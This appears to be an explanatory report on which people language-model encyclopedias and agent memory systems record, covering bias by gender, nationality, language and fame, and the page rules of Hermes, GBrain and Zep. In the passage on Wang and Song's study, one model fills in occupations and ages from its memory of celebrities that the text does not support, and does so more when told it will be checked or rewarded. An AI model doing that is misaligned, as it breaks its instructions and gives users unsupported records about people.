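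Grokipedia's present size is unclear, and even the official launch figure was too high. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* found that about 5% of the 874,955 pages it downloaded a few days after launch contained only a message that the page didn't exist yet. That leaves roughly 830,000 real articles, a count now more than a year old. Grokipedia may have grown considerably since, because the AI generates "more details and more stories", according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026).

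Being included also doesn't guarantee that an article will stay up to date. During Grokipedia's pause in updates, readers' suggested corrections piled up unanswered, according to Guyot's *Grokipedia ne répond plus* (2026). A person with a mistake in their biography had no working way to correct it until Grok began processing suggestions again, as CHIP Online reported in *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

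## Which people do language models know best, and does that affect what they record?

An encyclopedia written from a model's memory can include only the people the model names. GPTKB, the graph made entirely of facts a model supplied, should therefore show which groups are best represented in a model's memory. It now has three versions, each made with a different OpenAI model, and they differ in whether they include more women or more men.

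| | Version 1 | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Statements that someone is female | 15,000 | 196,000 | 34,000 |
| Statements that someone is male | 8,000 | 168,000 | 70,000 |
| Women per man | 1.9 | 1.16 | 0.49 |

The figures for version 1 come from Hu and colleagues. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analyses version 1.5. Version 2.0 appeared in August 2026. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives the totals for version 2.0 in one sentence but doesn't explain exactly what they count.

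### How the same people can produce opposite ratios

These are all counts of gender statements, and most people in the first two versions have none. Version 1 has 23,000 statements for 281,000 people, so at most 8% of people have one. In version 1.5, about 22% of the 1.2 million people have a stated gender. The version 1.5 totals also include fictional characters, among whom there are only 0.68 women per man.

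For version 1, Hu and colleagues also used a program that guesses gender from first names. It classed 47% of all the names as male and 37% as female, or 0.79 women per man, and could not classify the rest. In the gender statements, however, women are the majority, at 65%.

Both results can be correct if the model mentions gender more often for women. The ratio in the statements depends on two things:

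stated ratio = true ratio × (chance of stating a woman's gender / chance of stating a man's gender)

Suppose a graph contains 300 women and 700 men, and the model records the gender of 30% of the women and 10% of the men. The graph will then have gender statements for 90 women and 70 men. Counting them gives 1.29 women per man, when the true figure is 0.43. Gender is then missing not at random, as sexual orientation is in Wikidata.

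If the first-name guesses are right, the model behind version 1 was about 2.4 times as likely to state a woman's gender as a man's. Multiplying version 2.0's ratio by the same factor would give version 1.5's. The two graphs could therefore contain the same mix of women and men and differ only in whose gender the model states.

Version 1.5 has several signs of selective mention. Among politicians with a stated gender, there are 3.12 women per man. This is much more likely to be because GPT-4.1 seldom records that a male politician is male than because its knowledge covers three times as many female politicians as male ones. Among actors the ratio is 0.03, because the graph lists women separately as actresses. The ratio also differs between "person" (1.31) and "human" (0.88), although both labels describe the same kind of entity.

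Ghosh and colleagues notice a similar pattern in other personal facts. The most common ethnicity in the graph is African-American, and it appears almost entirely in entries for activists, jazz musicians, victims of hate crimes and politicians from two periods of American history. They conclude that the model records such facts mainly when they relate to why someone is notable.

This undermines another of their conclusions. They marked as false ChatGPT's answer that it would know more males than females, because the graph has 1.16 women per man. But nearly four in five people in the graph have no stated gender, so women could make up anywhere from about a tenth to about nine-tenths of everyone in the graph, and ChatGPT's answer may have been right.

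First names are also an unreliable substitute for stated gender. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) ran 10,000 Chinese names through Genderize.io, a service that guesses gender from names. The service labelled 79.3% of them and got 70.4% of those right. Specifying that the names were Chinese raised its accuracy to 73.7% but cut the share it labelled to 50.0%. Hu and colleagues used a different program, but it probably has trouble with Chinese names too.

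### Is debiasing the cause?

Both teams point to debiasing, or training meant to stop a model from favouring one group (here, men), but neither tested the idea. Hu and colleagues call it a likely reason for the balance in version 1, while Ghosh and colleagues write of "active gender debiasing" in GPT-4.1 as if it were established.

The first names in version 1 are the best evidence that the model may really bring up a larger share of women than volunteers have recorded. Of the names the program could classify by gender, 44% were women's, compared with 29% of the people with a stated gender in Wikidata. Selective mention of gender can't explain this difference, because a first name is there whether or not the model states a gender.

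It may also have made some of them up. *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to imagine the writer of various short phrases. In one, the writer described drawing themselves as a boy with blonde curls, and the model still made the writer female nine times out of ten. At least one OpenAI model of that period therefore leaned towards women when inventing people. This result isn't evidence about which real people a model remembers, but GPTKB also contains invented people.

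Debiasing explains other findings less well. Among people with a stated gender, version 1.5 of GPTKB has 39.5 women per man for nurses and 0.38 for software engineers, and training against stereotypes should have narrowed both gaps. The nurse ratio looks more like another case of selective mention, since Wikidata has about 4.4 women per man in that occupation, a ninth of GPTKB's figure.

Ghosh and colleagues also report that 43% of the nationalities with more women than men belong to English-speaking countries, and suggest that the debiasing worked mainly there. The figure means little without knowing how many of the other nationalities also belong to English-speaking countries.

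The surplus of women reversed in version 2.0. If debiasing had caused the surplus, OpenAI must have debiased GPT-5.1 less, or differently. That is possible, but the versions also differ in their prompts and in how they merge duplicate entries, so the reversal may have nothing to do with how OpenAI trained the model.

A direct test would need a model that is publicly available both before and after its final training. Researchers could give both versions the same list of men and women and count how often each mentions gender. If only the finished model mentioned it more often for women, the final training would be the likely cause. If both did, the difference would probably come from the text that models learn from.

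### An American memory

The evidence on nationality is more consistent. In all three versions, Americans far outnumber everyone else, and there are very few Chinese people. The table gives each nationality's share of the nationality statements in version 1.5 and its disparity ratio relative to the world's population.

| Nationality | Share of statements | Share of world population | Disparity ratio |
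|---|---|---|---|
| British | 12.4% | 0.8% | 15.5 |
| American | 31.5% | 4.3% | 7.3 |
| Canadian | 3.3% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| Indian | 3.6% | 18.2% | 0.20 |
| Chinese | about 1% | 17.6% | 0.06 |

Americans, Canadians and Australians, the three English-speaking nationalities in the table, account for half of all the statements. Americans and Canadians together have about twice the share that Shaik and colleagues found for North Americans in Wikidata. The ratios are rough because, as in that study, they use today's population, but they are too extreme for this to change the overall pattern.

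Version 1 had 119,000 Americans and 3,000 Chinese people, or about 40 to 1. Version 2.0 has 86,000 people for the USA and 1,000 for China, a difference of about 350 times relative to population.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers built the graph. The prompts are in English, and version 2.0 uses one to check whether each name is an English named entity "in Latin script" before it can become an entry. If GPT-5.1 wrote a scientist's name in Chinese characters, dropping it would be consistent with that prompt.

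The path a program takes through the graph may also affect which people it records. Ghosh and colleagues found that the non-English parts of version 1.5 form clusters with few routes back to English. A program that starts from an American engineer and stops after a few million names may never get far into the Chinese cluster, even if the model has plenty of information there.

### Asking about one person at a time

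Researchers can test whether a model knows someone by asking it about them. In July 2026, Li and Shi asked 36 models, 20 Western and 16 Chinese, about 4,685 people, projects and other entities for *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026). They call the resulting score NameRank.

Each model gets the same request to describe what it knows about the entity or reply "unknown". The request includes a short description to separate people who share a name, such as "a professor of mathematics at MIT working on PDEs" (partial differential equations). Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then compares the answer with a reference text. To count as recognition, the answer must contain at least one specific, true fact about that exact person that nobody could have guessed from the description. Naming one of the professor's theorems would count, but saying that she studies equations would not.

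NameRank = number of models that recognise the entity / 36

A score of 0.12 means about four of the 36 models knew the person. As a check, Li and Shi made up some people and projects, which scored 0.02 or less. They also had two other models judge a sample of the answers. Claude's verdicts were close to Gemini's, but GPT-5.1 was much stricter, and its verdicts lowered the score of computer science professors from 0.58 to 0.28. The order of the groups stayed the same, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than the scores themselves.

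| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| Computer science professors | 0.55 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 |
| Listed authors of the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |

The models tend to have better knowledge of projects than of the people who made them. Li and Shi compared ten project-maker pairs, and the project scored higher in seven. Tianshou, a software library, scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. The search company Perplexity scored 0.89, its founder Aravind Srinivas 0.75, and another co-founder, Johnny Ho, 0.28. In the three exceptions, the makers were already famous for other things.

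Ten pairs is a small sample, and the scoring may favour projects. Almost any good description of software includes a specific fact about what it does, and there is no equally easy fact to give about a person. But the scores for people who worked on a famous project but whose names are not widely associated with it support the same conclusion. The GPT-5 system card, which describes the model and its testing, lists contributors to one of the best-known products in the world, and hardly any model could provide any information about them.

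Li and Shi tried reminding the models of the connection by adding the project's name to the description of its maker, but the maker's score changed by only −0.01 on average. The models had to produce a further fact about the person, and they usually had none.

Usefulness doesn't guarantee recognition either. A site that tracked US visa appointments had nearly a million users at its peak but scored only 0.39. Li and Shi think the score was low because people told each other what the site did and seldom named it. The same could happen to a person whom documents call "the surveyor" or "the trainee engineer".

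NameRank's evidence on gender is also clearer than GPTKB's. Among computer science professors, men scored 0.085 higher than women, a statistically significant gap. In two smaller groups of researchers, the gaps of 0.025 and 0.055 could easily be due to chance. Li and Shi guessed gender from first names and had to leave out most Chinese and Korean names. The comparison also doesn't control for seniority or citations, so it can't show that models know women less well than men whose work is equally prominent. It does show that the surplus of women in GPTKB version 1.5 doesn't mean models generally know women better.

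The differences between countries are larger. Computer science professors in the United States scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India. The researchers supplied the names, so the route through a graph can't explain these differences. Li and Shi attribute the gap to the amount of English text that surrounds a researcher's work. In support, they found that professors at MIT and Berkeley were better known than professors with similar citation counts at the San Diego and Irvine campuses of the University of California. But all four universities are American, so this doesn't show that an Indian professor would score lower than an American one with the same number of citations.

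### The language of the question

Li and Shi repeated the test in Chinese for 240 entities, and no group's score changed by more than 0.04. But language makes a considerable difference when a model has to choose whom to mention.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, studied 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims. Russians credit the radio to Alexander Popov, for example, and Italians to Guglielmo Marconi. In June 2026 the researchers asked 11 models about these disputes in 12 languages and collected 75,896 usable answers. Some questions were open ("Who invented the radio?"), and others named two claimants and asked which one was responsible. Language models then recorded every claimant each answer named, so an answer that mentioned Popov but favoured Marconi was recorded as naming both.

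| Claimant | Language of the claim | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |
| Newton (calculus) | English | 100% | 100% |

Guey and colleagues found that asking models in the language of a claimant's country multiplied the odds of naming that claimant by 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so someone named half the time in other languages would be named about 64% of the time in the language of their country. For open questions alone, the odds were multiplied by 3.01, which would raise the same person's rate from 50% to 75%.

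The effect was weaker for dominant claimants such as Newton, whom the models name whatever the language. Longer answers can't explain the effect, because answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter on average. The length of the person's Wikipedia article in that language doesn't account for much of it either. Guey and colleagues suspect that the wider body of text in each language is responsible, but they couldn't measure that text.

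No human coders checked the study's labels, though a second model agreed with 98.4% of the decisions about who was named. Nine of the twelve languages are European, and the result for Chinese is based on one inventor. The models also nearly always answered in the language of the question, so the study can't separate the effect of reading in Russian from that of writing in Russian.

Still, it helps explain how language could matter so little for NameRank. Li and Shi supplied the name, so the models only had to recognise it. An open question requires the model to retrieve a name, and the language of the question affects which name it retrieves. An encyclopedia generated from English prompts relies on retrieval, so it is likely to omit people like Popov more often than people like Newton.

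Supplying names also helped the less famous claimants. The models presented a single inventor as settled fact 11.2% of the time when asked open questions, but 3.1% of the time when the question named two claimants.

### Does fame get into the notes?

When an agent works from meeting notes that name both the surveyor and the mayor, the model doesn't have to remember either of them. Recognition could still affect the record if the model adds what it already knows about either person.

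Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this on 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia biographies in the year to October 2026. They wrote short texts about an ordinary person and gave that person either the celebrity's name or one of up to four control names. Each control name shared the celebrity's first name, shared the surname, differed from the celebrity's name by a single edit, or was an unrelated name the researchers had made up. The texts were otherwise identical, so any difference in the results had to come from the name.

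Three models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, then labelled the person's occupation, age group, country and gender. Their instructions were to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer that they could not determine the label. Each model recognised between 93% and 99% of the celebrities when given only their names.

When the text contradicted what the models had learned in training, all three followed the text. For example, if it described someone with a film star's name as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, no model labelled the person an actor. Wang and Song found no such errors in this part of the study.

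When a text didn't give a person's occupation, age group or country, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes filled it in from memory, while Claude and Gemini never did. For example, Luna recorded Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment from a text that mentioned only that she liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden. Overall, Luna supplied the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for the celebrities than for the made-up names, the age group 14.9 points more often and the country 6.8 points more often.

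Of Luna's 359 labels that the text did not support, 354 (98.6%) were true of the celebrity. Checking them against Wikidata would therefore reveal almost no errors, even though they may have been false of the person in the text, who only shared the celebrity's name.

Fame made the effect stronger. For occupations, it was 30.7 points for people who had drawn steady attention all year and 7.3 points for those in the public eye for a single month. Sharing only a first name or a surname with a celebrity had no effect.

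The wording of the instructions mattered as well. When Wang and Song told the models that experts would check their labels and that inaccurate annotators would be dropped from the project, Luna's occupation figure rose from 17.0 to 25.7 points. The warning was intended to make the model careful, but it made Luna rely more on memory, perhaps because the model treated accuracy as being right about the celebrity. Promising a bonus for every specific answer raised the figure to 29.3.

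Adding a sentence to remind the model that the person might only share a name with a public figure removed the effect completely, and so did replacing each name with a placeholder. However, the reminder made Luna less accurate about gender, even when the pronouns made it clear (77.7% correct, down from 85.9%). Placeholders avoided that problem, but an agent that keeps pages on people needs their names at some stage.

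### A singer and a porter in the same notes

Suppose the housing charity's notes record only that a famous singer and the night porter came to an open day. An assistant that behaved like Luna might add the singer's occupation, age and country to the file, but it would have nothing to add about the porter. A later search for musicians could then find the singer, while a search for night staff would miss the porter.

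The audit suggests that this would happen only some of the time, and not at all with some models. If the notes mentioned ten celebrities and ten unknown people, Luna would probably fill in an occupation for about two of the celebrities and none of the unknown people. The risk might be higher if the page template had a space for occupation and no instruction to leave it blank, because Luna guessed more when it had a reason to give specific answers.

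The worst case is an unknown person with a famous name. If the "singer" is really a volunteer with the same name, the file could list the singer's career as the volunteer's. Adding a few real facts to the notes would help, since all three models followed the text whenever it contained information they could use.

The study also tested something closer to a judgment of importance by having the models rate job applicants for leadership on a scale of 1 to 10, using notes that mentioned only hobbies. A celebrity's name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, from 1.08. It raised Luna's by 0.22, but that increase was no longer statistically significant when Wang and Song repeated the analysis on celebrities they had held back and corrected for the number of tests. Claude gave nearly everyone a 5. Gemini had never filled in a celebrity's occupation from memory, so a model can pass the test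 of facts and still give different ratings because of a name.

Wang and Song did not ask any model to decide who should get an entry, a link or further research. Their texts were a few lines long and described one main person, so the study did not test how models treat a celebrity and an unknown person in the same document. Everyone in the sample was also very famous, mostly from film, sport, music and politics. The people in ordinary notes probably more closely resemble the computer science professors in NameRank, whom about half of the models recognise, and the audit included nobody like them.

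## How do agent memory systems decide who gets a page, a link or further research?

Wang and Song told their models whom to describe, but an agent that keeps its own memory first has to decide whether a person gets a page. It usually follows written instructions that anyone can read, and these vary a great deal in how much they leave to the model's judgment.

Karpathy's original note of 4 April 2026, whose design many people copied, sets no test for who should have a page and leaves the choice almost entirely to the model. He prefers to add sources one at a time, read the summaries and guide the model on what to emphasise, so an attentive owner can catch an omission as it happens. The note also allows for adding many sources at once with less supervision. In that case, the model's judgment of who is important determines who gets a page.

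### Hermes: a count and a judgment

Nous Research added to Hermes the threshold used on the housing charity's file. A person gets a page if they appear in two sources or are central to one. A passing mention, such as a name that appears once in a footnote, does not get a page.

| Decision | What the rules fix | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person relevant? | The owner states the record's subject at the start | Whether the person falls within that subject |
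| Do they get a page? | Two sources are enough | Whether someone is central to a single source, and which mentions are "passing" |
| What does the page link to? | At least two other pages | Which pages |
| What happens later? | New sources update the page | Which new facts to add |

These rules can conflict. The charity's receptionist might appear in two attendance lists, which is enough for a page, but both are passing mentions, and the agent shouldn't create pages for those. Neither rule has priority in the instructions, so the model has to choose. The agent also shouldn't create a page that has no cross-references, which makes it harder to add a person whose colleagues and workplace have no pages.

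The count works only if the agent notices the first mention. Suppose the director adds one document in March that mentions the night porter, and another in May. In March the porter gets no page, and the agent logs the files it changed but not the names it passed over. In May the agent looks for an existing page, finds none, and may treat this as the first mention. A wider search would find him in the March document, which is still in the folder, but the instructions only require a search for existing pages. If the director had added both documents together, the agent would have listed everyone in them before creating any pages, and would have counted two sources for the porter.

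In April, the agent for a wiki kept by Business Data Solutions (2026) put off creating pages for about 30 names from one source. It left each name as a link to a page that didn't exist yet, so that a later source could turn the link into a page. The names included the researchers Brynjolfsson and Manyika, so being well known in the field was not enough to get a page.

The agent created three entity pages and five concept pages from that source. Counting the summary, index and log, it changed 11 files, within the 10 to 15 that the wiki's design expects for a fairly rich source. Nous Research describes 5 to 15 pages per source as normal. These expected numbers may limit how many people get pages, whatever the written threshold, because a report that mentions 30 people would need twice the upper number to give each of them a page.

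### What the two-source rule does to a gap in mentions

Suppose person A appears in 5% of an owner's sources and person B in 10%, and that each source is independent of the others. These rates are invented. If a person appears in a share *p* of sources, the chance that they appear in at least two of *n* sources comes from the binomial formula:

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

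The chance of getting a page is 1 minus the chance of no mentions and minus the chance of exactly one. After 20 sources, A's chance is 1 − 0.358 − 0.377 = 0.26 and B's is 1 − 0.122 − 0.270 = 0.61. B comes up twice as often as A but is 2.3 times as likely to have a page. With 100 people like A and 100 like B, the record would have about 26 pages for the first group and 61 for the second.

| Sources so far | A has a page | B has a page | B's chance divided by A's |
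|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 1% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 26% | 3.1 |
| 20 | 26% | 61% | 2.3 |
| 50 | 72% | 97% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 96% | almost 100% | 1.04 |

The relative gap between A and B is widest at the start. With only two sources, a person has to appear in both, so the chance of qualifying is the square of the person's mention rate, and a twofold difference in rates becomes fourfold. The gap narrows as sources accumulate, because nearly everyone eventually reaches two mentions. But A qualifies after 40 sources on average, compared with 20 for B, and until then the owner uses a record that lacks A.

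A rule that gave everyone a page at the first mention would treat A and B more equally. After 20 sources, A would have a 64% chance of having a page and B an 88% chance, a ratio of only 1.4. The rule would also fill the record with pages about people the owner has no reason to look up.

Misspelled names make the two-source rule harder to meet. If transcripts spell B's name two ways, half the time each, and the agent treats the spellings as two people, B's chance of a page after 20 sources falls from 61% to 47%. People whose names the transcription software handles badly would be affected most. Real mentions also come in clusters. If three newspapers carry the same news agency story, everyone named in it has three sources in a day, though only one reporter chose to name them.

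These figures don't account for people who get a page because they are central to a single source. If the model reliably recognised when someone was central to a document, people like the surveyor would get a page at once, however rarely they came up. The research on salience gives some reason to doubt that the model would recognise this reliably.

### GBrain's notability gate

GBrain's rules have changed as the record has grown. By Tan's count, the number of people in it more than tripled in the two weeks after the first specification, to 4,383.

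The earliest rules were quite explicit. Besides people met in person, Tan gave a page to all of Y Combinator's staff and partners and to the founders it was currently funding. No model has to judge whether someone belongs to those groups, but who gets a page depends partly on whom Y Combinator chooses to hire and fund.

GBrain's instructions were less consistent later that month. According to a 19 April copy of the project's public description, anyone mentioned once would get a stub, or near-empty page. But GBrain's *Signal Detector*, the April instructions for a small model that checks every message the agent receives, listed creating pages for "one-off mentions" as a mistake to avoid.

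The current version uses a "notability gate" to decide this. Under Tessl's *Ingest Skill*, a copy of GBrain's general instructions for adding material, the agent first checks whether a person already has a page. If so, it updates the page without any test. If not, it creates a page only if the person is notable and it has something meaningful to write, either from a web search or from the existing record. The short version of the test defines a notable person as someone the owner "interacts with or discusses (not random mentions)". Anyone who fails either check remains a mention on another page.

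The rules fix the order of these checks and ban stubs, but the model decides which mentions are random and how much content is meaningful. The surveyor would probably pass, because the director discusses her at length. The porter might or might not pass, since one remark about a gas leak could count as a discussion of him or as a random mention.

The second check partly undoes the first, which judges notability by the owner's dealings with a person rather than by fame. A web search finds more about people whom journalists and employers have written about, so they meet the "meaningful content" standard more easily. The porter has almost no presence online, so his page would depend on whether the agent thought the charity's own notes were enough.

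Under an additional rule for meetings, the agent hasn't finished with a meeting until it has updated a page, or considered creating one, for each attendee and each company discussed. This rule doesn't cover people who were discussed but weren't in the room, who in the charity's case are the porter and perhaps the surveyor. For them, the agent has only the general instruction to check every name.

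The owner now has more control over when this happens. In April the small model ran on every message that wasn't purely operational. Now automatic capture is off until the owner turns it on, and without it the agent saves only what the owner asks it to. According to Tessl's *brain ops*, researching people also requires separate permission.

### One changed line

A 30 April copy of GBrain's *Idea Ingest Skill*, its instructions for saving articles, required a page for each article's author. The rule was still there in June, when another directory copied the skill from GBrain, and that copy listed skipping the author's page as a mistake.

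By October the requirement was gone. Under GBrain's *Idea Ingest Skill* (2026), an author gets a new page only if they pass the notability gate and the agent has "at least two independent, durable facts" about them beyond the article. Otherwise the agent puts the author's name and role on the article's page. The two versions are ordered here by the dates of these copies, not by GBrain's change history, but the newer one also matches the ban on stubs in the current general instructions.

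Under the old rule, the owner effectively made the decision by saving the article. The new rule has the model decide whether the author is notable, whether two facts are independent and whether they will last. The outcome also depends on what the agent can find.

Suppose an owner saves articles by 50 authors in London and 50 in Lagos, and all of them would pass the gate. The old rule produces 50 pages for each group. If the agent can find two suitable facts about 80% of the London authors and 40% of the Lagos authors, the new rule produces 40 pages for the London group and 20 for the Lagos group. London authors then have twice as many pages, even though the new rule doesn't mention place and the owner values the articles equally.

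The old rule had problems too. It gave a page to a tenant who had written one post about damp, and the page template prompts the agent to assess that person's motives and career. The new rule prevents many such pages, which is good for privacy and keeps the record easier to use. Tan's totals don't separate authors from other people, so the size of the effect on the real record is unknown.

### Who gets researched

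GBrain has also changed how it sorts people into its three tiers of research. In April, Tan described a system that automatically moved people up as they were mentioned more often. Tessl's *Enrich Skill*, the current copy of the instructions, defines the same tiers by a person's relationship to the owner.

| Research | Public description, April 2026 | Current instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Light | One mention | Worth tracking but not critical |
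| Moderate | Three mentions across different sources | Occasional contacts and industry figures |
| Full | A meeting, or eight or more mentions | Inner circle, close collaborators and key contacts |

Anyone can check a count of eight mentions, but the model has to infer from meetings and messages who is in the owner's inner circle, because only the owner knows for sure.

Tan wrote that, by counting mentions, the system "learns who matters without being told". But the counts measured how often people came up, and the higher thresholds made differences in frequency matter more. After 100 sources, A and B from the earlier example would almost certainly both have pages. If each mention came from a different source, though, A would have a 13% chance of reaching the eight mentions that trigger full research and B a 79% chance, making B about six times as likely to receive it.

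The relationship rule could correct this for a close colleague whom documents rarely name. It also takes fame into account, because "industry figures" get web research even if the owner hardly knows them, while a minor acquaintance gets less. Making the news is one of the events that should prompt the agent to research someone, so people in the news will tend to have fuller and more recent pages.

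The agent follows a few fixed rules to avoid attaching a stranger's career to someone's page. It treats a LinkedIn profile with fewer than 20 connections as probably belonging to the wrong person and skips it. If the name in a data service doesn't match the name in the record, it skips the data and flags the case. These precautions are sensible, but they will also tend to exclude correct information about people who barely use LinkedIn, who may well include porters and cleaners, and about people who changed their names when they married.

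### Links without a model

Linking is the part of GBrain that relies least on a language model. Every time the agent saves a page, an ordinary program looks for references to other pages and records a link for each, without calling a model.

The program also labels the links by matching patterns in the text. "Invested in" produces an investment link, "co-founded" produces a founding link, and "CEO of" produces a link between a person and their employer. If a page about a meeting refers to a person, the program labels that link "attended". If this rule works as Tan describes, it could record the surveyor as attending a meeting where she was only discussed.

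The labels are "attended", "works at", "invested in", "founded" and "advises", which suit an investor's records. None covers inspecting a building or reporting a gas leak, so the program would probably record the surveyor's connection to the block of flats as a plain mention. If the director asked which people had inspected the flats, the program couldn't answer from the labels alone, though a text search might find the surveyor.

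A person needs a page before anything can link to them. When a page mentions someone who has their own page, GBrain's instructions require a link back from that person's page. As a partial exception, the agent can write a link to a page that doesn't exist. The program then adds that page to a list of wanted pages and activates the link once someone creates the page. The porter would be on that list only if the agent had tried to link to him.

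Links make people easier to find. Tan reports that, in a test on 240 pages written by a language model, the top five search results included 83% of the relevant pages before the change that introduced automatic links and 95% after it. The share of those five results that were relevant rose from 39% to 45%. Pages with many incoming links also rank higher, which favors people who are already well connected in the record.

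### Zep: from a message to a graph

Zep, a memory service for AI agents, uses a program called Graphiti to turn each message or document into nodes and facts. A person the model extracts gets a node after a single mention, with no separate test for creating a page, so most of the judgment about importance happens when the model extracts names.

Suppose on Monday 2 March 2026 the charity's director tells an assistant that Ruth Ames took over the inspection last Friday and that the night porter has smelled gas again. The table follows the six steps in Zep's *How Graph Creation Works*, with details from *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025).

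| Step | What the program fixes | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract entities | It supplies the four previous messages as context and always includes the speaker | Whether Ames, the porter and the inspection are entities |
| 2. Extract facts | Each fact connects entities | Whether to record that Ames runs the inspection |
| 3. Date the facts | It uses the date of the message as a reference point | That "last Friday" means 27 February |
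| 4. Match entities | It finds existing nodes with similar names or summaries | Whether Ames is the "R. Ames" already in the graph |
| 5. Match facts | It gives priority to newer information | Whether the new fact repeats or contradicts an old one |
| 6. Summarise | It updates the summaries of the nodes | What Ames's summary should include |

If the graph already listed Dev Malik as running the inspection, the model should detect the contradiction at step 5. The program would then mark Malik's role as ending on 27 February but keep the record, so the assistant could still answer questions about who was in charge before.

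The rule about speakers guarantees the director a node just for writing to the assistant. Whether the people the director mentions get nodes depends on the model, and the porter, whom the message doesn't name, is the most likely to be missed. After the first extraction, Graphiti has the model check its output for invented or overlooked entities. This check may catch the porter, but Rasmussen and colleagues don't report how many missed people it recovers.

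Developers can influence all six steps by writing their own instructions and by giving Zep an ontology, a list of the kinds of entities and relationships that matter to their application. A developer building a sales assistant might define "customer", "product" and "company". A customer's receptionist fits none of these, even if they control access to the person the salesperson wants to meet. Zep describes the ontology as guidance for the model, so the model may still record the receptionist, but the ontology directs its attention to other people. The developer chooses the ontology once, before seeing any users' messages, and the users may never find out about it.

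Zep's policy on uncertain matches is the opposite of LLMpedia's. When it isn't clear whether "Sarah" and "Sarah Brown" are the same person, Zep prefers to keep two nodes, because a wrong merge is hard to undo. This helps keep people who share a name separate, but it may split one person's facts between two thin nodes. Zep expects a search to find both nodes in many cases.

A person left out of the graph can still appear in the stored sources. Zep keeps the original message and can search it, and Hermes and GBrain also keep their sources. An assistant could still find the porter by searching for "gas leak", but not by looking through the people in the graph.

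Rasmussen and colleagues tested whether Zep helps an assistant answer questions about past conversations. It scored 94.8% on one benchmark, compared with 93.4% for an earlier system. Such a test would reveal that a person was missing from Zep's records only if one of the questions was about them.

### Grading facts as they arrive

A system can also rate the importance of each fact before saving it. In May 2026, a contributor account, garrytan-agents (2026), in *v0.31.6 feat*, proposed this for GBrain, and Tan accepted it. A language model grades every fact it extracts from new meeting notes and conversations as high, medium or low:

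- High covers life events, major commitments and changes in health or relationships. The program saves these facts immediately.
- Medium covers lasting preferences and beliefs, which wait for an overnight process when they arrive through the routine import of files.
- Low covers "logistical noise", such as restaurant orders. The program drops these facts.

The model assigns the grade, and the rules determine what happens for each grade. The contributor switched from Claude Haiku, a small model, to the larger Claude Sonnet because they considered grading hard.

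An early draft of the change also shows how a system can lose facts without anyone judging them unimportant. The model graded each fact, but a coding mistake discarded the grades, so every fact got the default grade of medium. Because the import saved only high-grade facts, it would have rejected all of them, including those the model had graded high. The developers found and fixed the mistake before Tan accepted the change.

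The grades apply to facts, so they affect how much the record contains about a person who already has a page. The contributor's main example of a high-grade fact is the owner telling their father about a separation. A note that the surveyor is coming at ten on Thursday looks more like logistics, even though the flats can't reopen without her. Receptionists, drivers and porters appear mostly in notes like this, and if the model gives those notes low grades, their pages could stay nearly empty however often the owner relies on them.

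## Does an early judgment of importance grow stronger as the record is used?

An early judgment can affect later ones because an agent reads its memory before adding to it. Suppose the charity's file has a page on the mayor but none on the night porter, who smelled the gas leak, and the director asks who could speak at a residents' meeting about safety. The agent searches the file, finds the mayor's page and suggests the mayor. When it saves the conversation, it adds a fact and a link to the mayor's page, making that page easier to find next time, but adds nothing about the porter.

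As Tan describes it, GBrain is designed to have the agent notice names in a message, search the record, respond, then update the pages and link them. According to an earlier description of GBrain, an agent with this loop does better than one without it, and the difference "compounds daily". One person's advantage over another in the record might compound in the same way.

Links made a bigger difference in a later test by Tan than in the earlier one. With the graph of links, 49.1% of the top five search results were relevant, compared with 17.7% without it. Mistakes can also last. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes reading and writing as a feedback loop in which one bad entry can affect an agent's memory for many steps afterwards. This doesn't show that an early lead grows, because a lead can last without growing.

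### When a lead widens

The simplest model of such a loop is Pólya's urn. Suppose person A has two links and person B has one. The agent retrieves one person at a time, with probability equal to that person's share of the links, and each retrieval gives the person retrieved another link.

A's chance of being first is 2/3. If the agent retrieves A, A's share of the links rises to 3/4, and if it retrieves B, A's share falls to 2/4. The expected share is therefore:

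2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3

The same holds at every later step. A's lead over B will probably grow, perhaps to 200 links against 100, but on average A's share of the links stays at two thirds.

Individual records can end up far from this average. In the long run, the probability that A's share settles below *x* is *x*². B therefore ends up ahead of A in a quarter of records, while A ends up with more than 90% of the links in 19%. Chance matters much less once a record has grown. If A and B start with 20 and 10 links, B ends up ahead in only about 3% of records.

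Luck also averages out within large groups. If 100 people start with two links each and another 100 start with one, the first group's share of all links will settle between about 61% and 72% in roughly 95% of records. Some people in the second group will gain many links, but the gap between the groups will barely change.

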